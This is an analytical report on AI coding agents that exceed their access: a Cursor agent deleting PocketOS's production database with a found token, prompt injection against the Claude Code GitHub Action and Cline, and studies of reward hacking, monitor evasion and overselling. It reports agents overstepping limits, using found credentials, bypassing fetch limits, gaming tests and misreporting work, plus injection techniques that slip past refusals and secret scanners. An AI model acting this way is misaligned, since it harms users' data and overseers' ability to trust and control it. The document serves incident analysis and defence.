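The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April, but some outlets misdated it. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although the 25th was a Saturday and the article also places the incident one day after 23 April. Crane published his post on the 25th and wrote in it that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has the correct date.

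On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment service, was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

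### A token for managing web domains

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He did not know that it could also delete storage, and he wrote that Railway gave no warning when he made it. Abdelwahab replied for Railway on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. The wholesaler's invoice bot also had more access than it needed, but its developer knew that the supervisor role was too broad.

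Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers could not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists three narrower options. A workspace token covers one team's area, a project token covers one project and can be limited to one environment, and OAuth gives outside applications specific permissions. He concludes that the right scope existed but Railway had not made it obvious.

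Crane was therefore wrong that tokens had no limits at all, but a token with the right scope for this job probably didn't exist. Workspace and project tokens restrict where a program can act, and Abdelwahab mentions no restriction on what it can do there. A company's public web addresses normally lead to its production system, so a token for managing them would need access to production and could probably have deleted the production volume too. Crane needed a token that worked only for domains. The only option described as having permissions that specific was OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications. After the incident, a Railway customer, sungkhum, asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would change its infrastructure, and people who replied still wanted scoped keys.

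### Immediate deletion and attached backups

Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had to confirm the deletion and then had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's API deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated build and deployment programs rely on this because they are designed to log in, send a command and have it run. A prompt to type the volume's name could interrupt them, and an agent could answer it as easily as a person. Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to an employee. A delay is simpler because Railway doesn't need to know whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request.

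The backups didn't help Crane because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. He quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He argues that such backups protect against none of the failures that matter. That goes a little too far, because they can still help restore a table that somebody overwrote by mistake.

Abdelwahab describes the loss differently. He says the deletion extended to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, so the data had survived. PocketOS could not see or restore that copy and had to work without it until Railway stepped in.

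### Rules the agent did not follow

Crane had put safety rules in the project's settings, and Cursor also gives its agent rules. He wrote that both safeguards "failed simultaneously". Both sets of rules were text in the model's input, alongside the task, the error message and the files it had read. A language model generates its next step from all of this text. It often follows the rules, but they do not block a command that breaks them.

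Leung and colleagues distinguish between written policies, human review, and technical controls, such as a permission system that refuses the delete command. They rate from 0 to 3 how well an organisation enforces an agent's limits. A rule that exists only in a prompt scores 0, which is the score PocketOS received.

The rules that Crane quotes also fit the incident poorly. One was never to guess. The other, from Cursor, was not to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A careful programmer would see that the reason for the rule also applied to the volume, and a capable model should too, but nobody had written a rule for that case. Leung and colleagues write that the agent was reportedly told not to touch production. Crane quotes no such rule, and it would not have stopped the agent if the agent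 really mistook the volume for a staging one.

A more exact instruction might also have failed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, includes a case in which an agent's changes destroyed a developer's store of user accounts. The developer furiously told the agent what it had done, but two messages later reported an error showing that the agent's new changes would have deleted the store again.

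### What a fixed script would have done

If PocketOS had given the staging task to a fixed script, the script would have tried the credential its author supplied, and the staging system would have rejected it. The script might have retried a few times before stopping with an error, and a programmer would then have corrected the credential. The script would not have found the domain token, because it had no instruction to open the file that held it.

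A script with the wrong volume ID in its delete command can destroy production data just as quickly, but the command is in the code beforehand, where a colleague may notice the mistake. At PocketOS there was no such command to review. The agent tried to fix a credential problem, decided to delete a volume, searched for another credential and used it without checking what the volume contained.

These steps are all normal in programming. Engineers delete and rebuild test storage and look up tokens in configuration files. They also want an agent to get past small obstacles without asking about each one. But an engineer who found an unfamiliar token would have had reason to ask whose it was and what it was for, and Crane could have answered in a minute.

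Nobody had given the agent this token for its task, but it could read the file that held it. Railway could not tell the difference because the token was valid, and, as Abdelwahab writes, it treated the request as it would one from a deployment script. Using a found credential does not seem to be limited to one product. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that some small models used an administrator password they had come across, mostly after the database had refused them.

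### Recovery and Railway's changes

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

It recovered the data that weekend. Leib (2026) reports in the ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. (Tom's Hardware reproduces his message with Monday's date, perhaps because of a time zone difference.) Cooper told ABC that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. That is consistent with an outage of about two days, because Cooper was counting from their conversation, not the deletion. If the restoration took half an hour, most of the delay probably came from reaching someone who knew about the off-site copy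 and could use it.

Kaya and colleagues describe two earlier cases in which data was recovered the way PocketOS's was. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of an application that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building, during a declared freeze on changes. Replit's rollback feature restored the database. In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database hosted by Amazon, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored it a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, the agent could not reach the surviving copy.

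Railway changed its API within four days of the PocketOS deletion. Volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted through the dashboard, and Railway delays deleting their backups too. Abdelwahab also promised to make each token's access level clearer, but he did not announce tokens limited to particular operations. In October, after the separate breach in which an intruder decrypted customers' variables, Railway cancelled all API and project tokens created before the breach, according to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026).

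With the 48-hour delay in place, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself, because he noticed it within ten minutes. But a firm that closes for the weekend could lose a volume on Friday afternoon and not notice until Monday, after the period had expired. The delay also doesn't protect against an agent that logs in to the database and empties its tables.

Railway would like agents to connect through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Users choose which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent got around Railway's safer routes with a token from a file, and an agent connected through MCP could do the same if it could read such a file and run commands.

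### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's share of the blame for a later post. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token. Others blamed Crane himself.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for letting the agent work with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give it access to production code. Neither quite fits Crane's account, in which the agent was working in staging and found the token itself. One reply to sungkhum is more accurate, saying that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. PocketOS had left one there, and it had also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. Crane's best answer is that he could not guard against a power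 he didn't know the token had. That is a fair defence of storing the token, but it does not explain why the company's only other usable backup was three months old.

Railway can say that it carried out a valid command sent with its customer's own token. It also offered narrower tokens, kept an off-site copy, restored the data and fixed the problem within days. But Railway had already built a 48-hour delay into deletions made through its dashboard, which weakens this defence. It therefore understood the danger of immediate deletion, yet had left an older API route without a delay.

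ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either. (The article also wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.) The best case for Cursor comes from its documentation. In May 2026 Cursor told users that terminal commands needed their approval by default, that they could turn on automatic approval if they accepted the risk, and that its list of pre-approved commands was "not a security guarantee". The agent had sent the deletion as a terminal command. If the same default applied in April, Cursor should have shown the command to somebody at PocketOS and waited for approval.

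Crane does not mention whether this happened, and much of the case against Cursor depends on it. If PocketOS had switched on automatic approval, it had accepted a risk that Cursor warned about. If somebody approved the command without reading it properly, the safeguard existed but gave little protection. Leung and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of its own coding agent, which found that users approve most requests and become less attentive as the number of requests grows.

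Cursor may also have failed to ask when it should have. Crane points to an earlier failure in Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything. In the forum thread *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, a user reported that the agent had run destructive commands after being told to run nothing, and a Cursor team member called this "a critical bug". In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, another user complained that the list of approved commands blocked nothing in one automatic mode. These posts show that Cursor's controls had failed or confused people before, but they don't show that the controls failed at PocketOS.

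Requiring approval for commands would not have kept the agent from finding the token. By August 2026, Cursor's default setting let the agent read files without asking, even outside the project folder. Users can block particular files, but they have to know which ones contain something dangerous, and Crane thought this token could only manage domains.

Nobody had asked the model to delete anything, but it proposed an irreversible step using a key meant for something else. Anthropic could still argue that its model only proposes commands, and that Cursor, PocketOS and Railway decided what those commands could do. No developer can promise that a model will never propose a bad one. Crane expected to be told that he should have used a better model, but he was already paying for Anthropic's flagship. Newer models have not ended such accidents. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена.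 Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Two months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The parties' defences are mostly compatible. Each party can point to a precaution that another could have taken, and several of those precautions would each have prevented the loss or made it minor. Railway's was probably the easiest, since it had already built the delay and only had to apply it to one more route. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another company, which would have helped no matter what caused the deletion. The model's choice set off the incident, but it was the hardest part to predict.

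### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive command nobody had requested, and had not read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given," it wrote. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and the line appeared in headlines.

The agent wrote this confession after the deletion, when Crane questioned it. A language model generates such an answer from the text it is given, which here would have included the rules, the commands it had run and Crane's question. It cannot reliably inspect the computation that produced the earlier command. A second copy of the model, given the same record, would probably write much the same confession without having deleted anything. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can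 be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what the user seems to want. An owner who asks why his database was just deleted is therefore likely to get an apology.

The agent's wording fits this. It admitted that it had guessed, but it also cited the rule about git commands, which it had not literally broken, and then said it had violated every rule. A person trying to reconstruct what went wrong might have pointed out that the git rule did not mention storage.

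Replit's agent had produced a similar statement nine months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking when its queries came back empty. Nobody can check whether anything like panic occurred, but the agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which proved false when the rollback worked.

Parts of the PocketOS statement can be checked. Railway confirms the delete command, and Crane could compare the quoted rules with his settings and with Cursor's published rules. The agent's claim that it took the volume for a staging volume is plausible but harder to test, because an agent that had never considered which environment the volume belonged to could have written the same sentence. The remedy depends on which happened, since a clearer label on the volume would help an agent that confuses two environments but might do little for one that doesn't check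 which one it is in.

Records made at the time are better evidence. They include the full prompt, the files the agent opened, each command it ran and any reasoning it wrote before acting. That reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading, but the agent did not write it in reply to an accusation. Leung and colleagues want companies to keep such records, along with logs of which credentials the agent used, so that an outsider can establish what happened without relying on anyone's account. Kaya and colleagues advise comparing the database before and after to find out what an agent has damaged, rather than trusting the agent's report.

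## Agents misled by text they read: the Claude Code GitHub Action, 2026

The PocketOS agent went wrong without an attacker. An outsider can also deliberately steer an agent through prompt injection, which means writing text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. The outsider needs no password because the agent already has access. Microsoft documented a case in June 2026 involving an agent that programmers use to handle bug reports and proposed code changes.

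### What the agent was for

Many programmers use GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, to test their code and publish new versions. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, usually a temporary virtual one. Depending on the job, the runner may hold a token for the code repository, cloud credentials, keys to outside services and tokens for publishing the finished software.

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on that machine. A project's maintainers can set it to start when somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) or proposes a change to the code. The agent reads the text and any changed files, then posts comments. In some set-ups it also edits files and proposes its own changes. On a public project almost anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, so strangers may write much of what the agent reads.

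The action sends the model the maintainers' instructions together with the issue's title, description and comments. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority over text in a document, but a well-written bug report can sometimes overcome this learned tendency. The program around the model then carries out whatever step the model proposes, using the runner's access. Database software avoids a similar problem by accepting commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can't turn into a command, but language models have no equally strict separation.

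### The gap Microsoft found

Anthropic had anticipated the danger. If maintainers let people without editing rights trigger the agent, the action removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran commands. But Microsoft (2026) found that the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection. It ran inside the main program, whose environment still held secrets, including the project's key for Anthropic's models.

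Microsoft's researchers tested this in a laboratory with the protection for commands switched on. They put an instruction in the kind of text outsiders submit, and the agent revealed the key. The model had been trained to refuse to reveal credentials, and a GitHub scanner hides recognisable secrets in logs and comments, but the researchers got past both safeguards by disguising the request and the output.

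A real attacker would also have needed a way to get the key out, such as an agent that posts public comments. The attacker could then have used the key to run Anthropic's models at the project's expense. Any greater loss would have depended on what else the maintainers had given the runner.

Microsoft told Anthropic about the gap on 29 April, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May. The file-reading tool now blocks access to certain sensitive system files, whatever the model requests. Microsoft reports no abuse of the gap, but its researchers began the work after seeing people try injections on similar agents from several vendors. One attempt hid its instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. In another, an apparently ordinary feature request led an agent to add code for stealing visitors' login sessions to a documentation page. A person or another automated job would still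 have had to accept the change. The target was a copy of a major documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

### The Cline release

An agent built on the same action had already been involved in a real theft. In December 2025, the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up the agent to sort incoming issues. They let it run commands on the runner, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands on the runner.

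The agent appeared to have little authority, since it could read the code and edit issues but not change the code or publish anything. But the agent and the nightly job that published new versions shared a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. An outsider who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run them with access to the publishing credentials. A maintainer who reviewed only the agent's own permissions would have missed this risk.

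Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one.

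Eight days later somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline released a corrected version and revoked the token after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a count of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package several times. Cline points out that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nothing malicious reached users, but whoever published it could have used the same token to publish something harmful.

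Cline describes how an outsider could have reached the token through the agent, but does not confirm that the publisher got it that way. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before he published his findings and used it against the agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) gives the same route but qualifies it with "reportedly". Cline also credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly jobs, which makes the route likely. The injection alone would not have been enough, because the attacker also needed the company to miss a credential it meant to replace, as happened at Cloudflare.

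### The confused deputy

Programs could be tricked into misusing their authority long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the bills.

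Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler acted for the user when it wrote the debugging output and for Tymshare when it wrote the statistics, but it could not specify which authority the operating system should apply to each file.

The GitHub agent was in much the same position. Its credential was valid and the agent was genuine, but the request came from a stranger, not the maintainers. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which an outsider uses the authority that the owner delegated to the agent. Lists of approved addresses and credential rotation might have stopped Okta's intruder, but they do little against this. The request comes from the agent's usual machine, so it passes the address check, and rotation only gives the agent a new credential to misuse. Both measures help if the attacker copies the credential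 and tries it elsewhere.

Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Anthropic's fix has the same limitation. It protects particular files, but the agent still reads strangers' text on a machine that may hold other secrets.

His preferred remedy was a capability, which identifies one object and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This works for a compiler because its author knows, for each line of code, whether the program is acting for the user or the company. An agent derives each step from a mix of text written by different people, and the model cannot reliably identify whose request led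 to a particular step.

### A rule-based bot reading the same comment

Suppose a project sorted its issues with a fixed program that marked any issue containing the word "crash" as urgent. A stranger could get a trivial complaint marked urgent by including the word, and might do worse if the programmer had made a mistake, such as pasting the issue's title into a system command without checking it. Hardy's compiler had no such bug in its output code, and a file name was still enough to misdirect its authority. But it could only write debugging output to that file, because that was the operation its programmer had given it. If a stranger wrote a paragraph asking the issue-sorting program to find a password and post it, the program would only check the paragraph for the word "crash".

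The GitHub Action also had an ordinary coding flaw, which an outsider could exploit without misleading the model. Tenable (2026) reported to Anthropic in February that an outsider could include a configuration file in a proposed change. When a trusted user started the action on that change, the action ran what the file specified without asking for approval, which exposed the job's secrets. Anthropic's fix to the code closed that route.

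Prompt injection is harder to correct because the agent must act on ordinary sentences to be useful. Bug reports are full of legitimate instructions, such as which program to run to reproduce a fault. A filter that removed all instructions would remove much of what a maintainer needs the agent to read.

### How often injected instructions work

Published success rates run from zero to 99%, largely because some tests use a fixed text while others let the attacker learn from failure.

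Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted instructions with fixed wording in files, settings and command output that agents would meet during 40 programming and administration tasks. Across 19 models, many of them now old, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, often because it treated them as a necessary part of the job. It also finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result might not have noticed the attack.

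They then compared defences on five models, using attacks and tasks on which agents had proved especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to the agent not to follow injected commands | 14.3% |
| Labels showing where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text | 44.0% |
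| Qwen Guard, another screening model | 43.8% |

Explicit instructions did best, so written rules are worth having even though they failed at PocketOS. One attack in seven still succeeded, even though the attacker never changed the wording in response. With the added instructions, one model completed more of its ordinary tasks, but another's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested an attacker that learns. Fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and attacks written by people now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to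 book a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make it also record a blood pressure reading. The unwanted actions were harmless, so the test measures whether a model keeps to its user's request. A model might do better against an openly harmful instruction, though the researchers at Microsoft had little trouble making their own instructions look routine.

The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over the full run. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1%. The attacking agents in this test also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against it within 150 attempts, so a near-perfect score can result from testing with a weak attacker.

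Attackers also did better when they could build on earlier successes. Against an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker failed to break 35% of scenarios after 150 attempts when it started each scenario without past examples. When it could add each success to a shared list of examples, it failed to break only 5%.

Vendors' figures should be read with the same care. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but that in a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If that rate held for public code projects, and success on each were independent, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 50 projects would have about a 64% chance of getting into at least one. Success rates also depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the earlier Claude Opus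 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Attackers outside a laboratory may be noticed before they can make hundreds of attempts. But a public GitHub project's workflow settings are also public, so an attacker can build a copy of the project and rehearse on it. The attacker who practised on a copied documentation project seems to have done this.

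Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google normally runs outside the model, so Google's products should resist attacks better than these results suggest. In a smaller test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using no more than 25 attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show how much the outside defences contributed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

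### Checking permission outside the model

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone. Surapani and colleagues want separate software to check every tool call the model proposes, comparing its operation, target and details with what the owner delegated. Injected text can change what the model proposes but cannot rewrite the software's rules. A screening model such as Llama Guard gives weaker protection because it has to process the attacker's text, which may mislead it too.

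For an agent that only sorts issues, the check can be very strict. The software might accept only requests to add one of ten approved labels to the issue that started the job. A stranger who gained complete control of the model could then only mislabel that issue, which is about what they could do to the rule-based bot. Like Hardy's capabilities, this check ties the permission to one object.

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two" for agents with wider duties. An agent's workflow should have at most two of three capabilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The agent in Microsoft's laboratory had all three. Maintainers applying the rule have to look beyond the agent's own permissions, because an agent may have indirect access to secrets. Cline's agent, for example, could reach the publishing credentials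 only through the shared cache.

A check on each operation works less well for an agent that writes code. The agent on the copied documentation project searched the files, read one and proposed a change, and its owner had authorised all three operations. To catch this, the software would also need to detect that a stranger's text had prompted the change, and Surapani and colleagues argue that it should track where such text came from. It could then require a person to approve the change. But nearly everything an issue-handling agent does begins with somebody's issue, so on a public project almost every change could need approval.

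Steps that are individually permitted can also be harmful in combination. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are routine administrative tasks that together make up a ransomware attack. Surapani and colleagues include limiting such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

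## How often agents go beyond their task

PocketOS lost a database and Cline lost control of a release, but single incidents can't show how often agents misuse their access. Measuring that requires counting both the failures and the occasions when a failure was possible. Developers and outside testers published several such counts in 2026. The rates range from about one in 120 million to 63%, largely because each uses a different denominator.

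### Anthropic's review of its own agents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites. Some happened while Anthropic was testing the models, and others while its staff were using Claude for their own work. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

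In two of the cases, Claude found the credentials itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found valid access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the map's server directly. During a researcher's statistics project, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. Web maps and dashboards often send a token to every visitor's browser, so finding one may not require a break-in. But the agencies had presumably issued these tokens for viewing a page, and, like the domain token at PocketOS, they allowed more than that.

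Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The cases are examples, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how often Claude met a similar obstacle and stopped. The total number of runs would be a poor substitute for that count, since many runs involve no such obstacle.

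### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

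Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms in general. The company thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible because Anthropic had asked for examples. The tip counts as going beyond the task if the definition includes any action the developer regretted, but it might not if the definition includes only broken instructions. Tighter control of credentials would not have prevented it, because the form was open to anyone.

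The tip was marked as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. The police found no sign of a breach in their systems but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was longer than two months, and most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Bot Mutiny cites TechCrunch's report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. (Anthropic's own note gives 8 October, the day TechCrunch says the two sides met.)

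Anthropic had described the likely reason before it found the tip. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of transcripts (the records of what a model did in each run). Anthropic had the records and reviewed some of them, whereas GSA's custodians could not open their bots' logs for almost three years. If reviewers sample one transcript in ten at random, a single bad run has a 90% chance of going unreviewed.

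After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, dropped others and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests, a useful check that covers only behaviour Anthropic already knew about. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a lab that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent verification. Without that, outsiders have to rely on the developer to find failures and decide which to publish.

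### Tests that leave room to cheat

Gray Swan, an outside tester, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and averaged each model's rate of cheating across them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

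Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, which has little to do with access, but also crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The differences between models are large enough to matter when choosing one. The lowest score, Astra's 0.8%, is less precise than it looks because it may rest on a handful of cases. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so one variant for each of the 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. Some of the other percentages don't fit a total of 125, so there must have been more runs than that. The average could also hide a weak spot, because a model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario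 and never in the other 24 would get the same score.

Test designers have to build scenarios like these so that cheating is possible and a grader can recognise it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This method gives reliable counts, but every run contains a chance to cheat, whereas an agent at work may encounter one once a week or hardly ever.

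The wording of instructions also affects how often agents cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security exercises under three sets of instructions, and each of the 1,518 records was audited. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when told not to.

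Kouremetis contrasts his 37.1% with two lower estimates, 0.3% from the US standards agency NIST and 3.4% from a study called Meerkat, and concludes that the truth is ten times worse. The comparison with Meerkat is reasonable because both figures are shares of successful attempts, but NIST's figure is a share of all logs, including failed attempts. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises and solved 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts were passes obtained by cheating. That 15% is more comparable to NIST's 0.3%, though it is still about fifty times higher. Differences in models, exercises and auditing method could each explain part of the gap.

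### Rates from ordinary use

Records of real work avoid the artificial temptation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 sessions of programmers using coding agents. Some came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from staff at Transluce, where Zhang works. A language model graded each session against written criteria. One behaviour it checked for was "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission, for instance by merging code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved it.

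Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions (about 95) and 0.0% of 3,671 Transluce sessions (at most one). A case was severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences. Severe overselling, in which the agent claims more success than it had, occurred in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of the Transluce sessions. Zhang designed the criteria to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the grader may have missed some real ones.

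The two groups of programmers probably differed in which models they used, what work they gave the models and how closely they supervised it. Zhang warns against comparing models with these data because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions. The same caution applies to a company using either rate to predict its own. A firm whose staff work like Transluce's might see almost nothing, while another might see a serious case in every 50 sessions.

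Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, gives a less exact account of ordinary use. It describes heavy use inside the company for coding and other work, sometimes with little human interaction. The company had found the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and had seen "rare cases" in which earlier versions actively hid what they were doing. Staff had not given the model permission to manage access controls, so it should not have been able to grant itself new rights as the intruder did through Microsoft's test application. But Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the dangers it was assessing.

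Users' complaints are more numerous and harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Its classifier labelled 237 as unauthorised access, 49 as credential misuse and 622 as destructive actions, and a report can have several labels. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions they came from. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly excessive search, which would make severe cases look more common than they are. They also can't post about misuse they never noticed, such as an agent's use of a borrowed key, which may leave no visible sign.

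### Why the rates cannot be pooled

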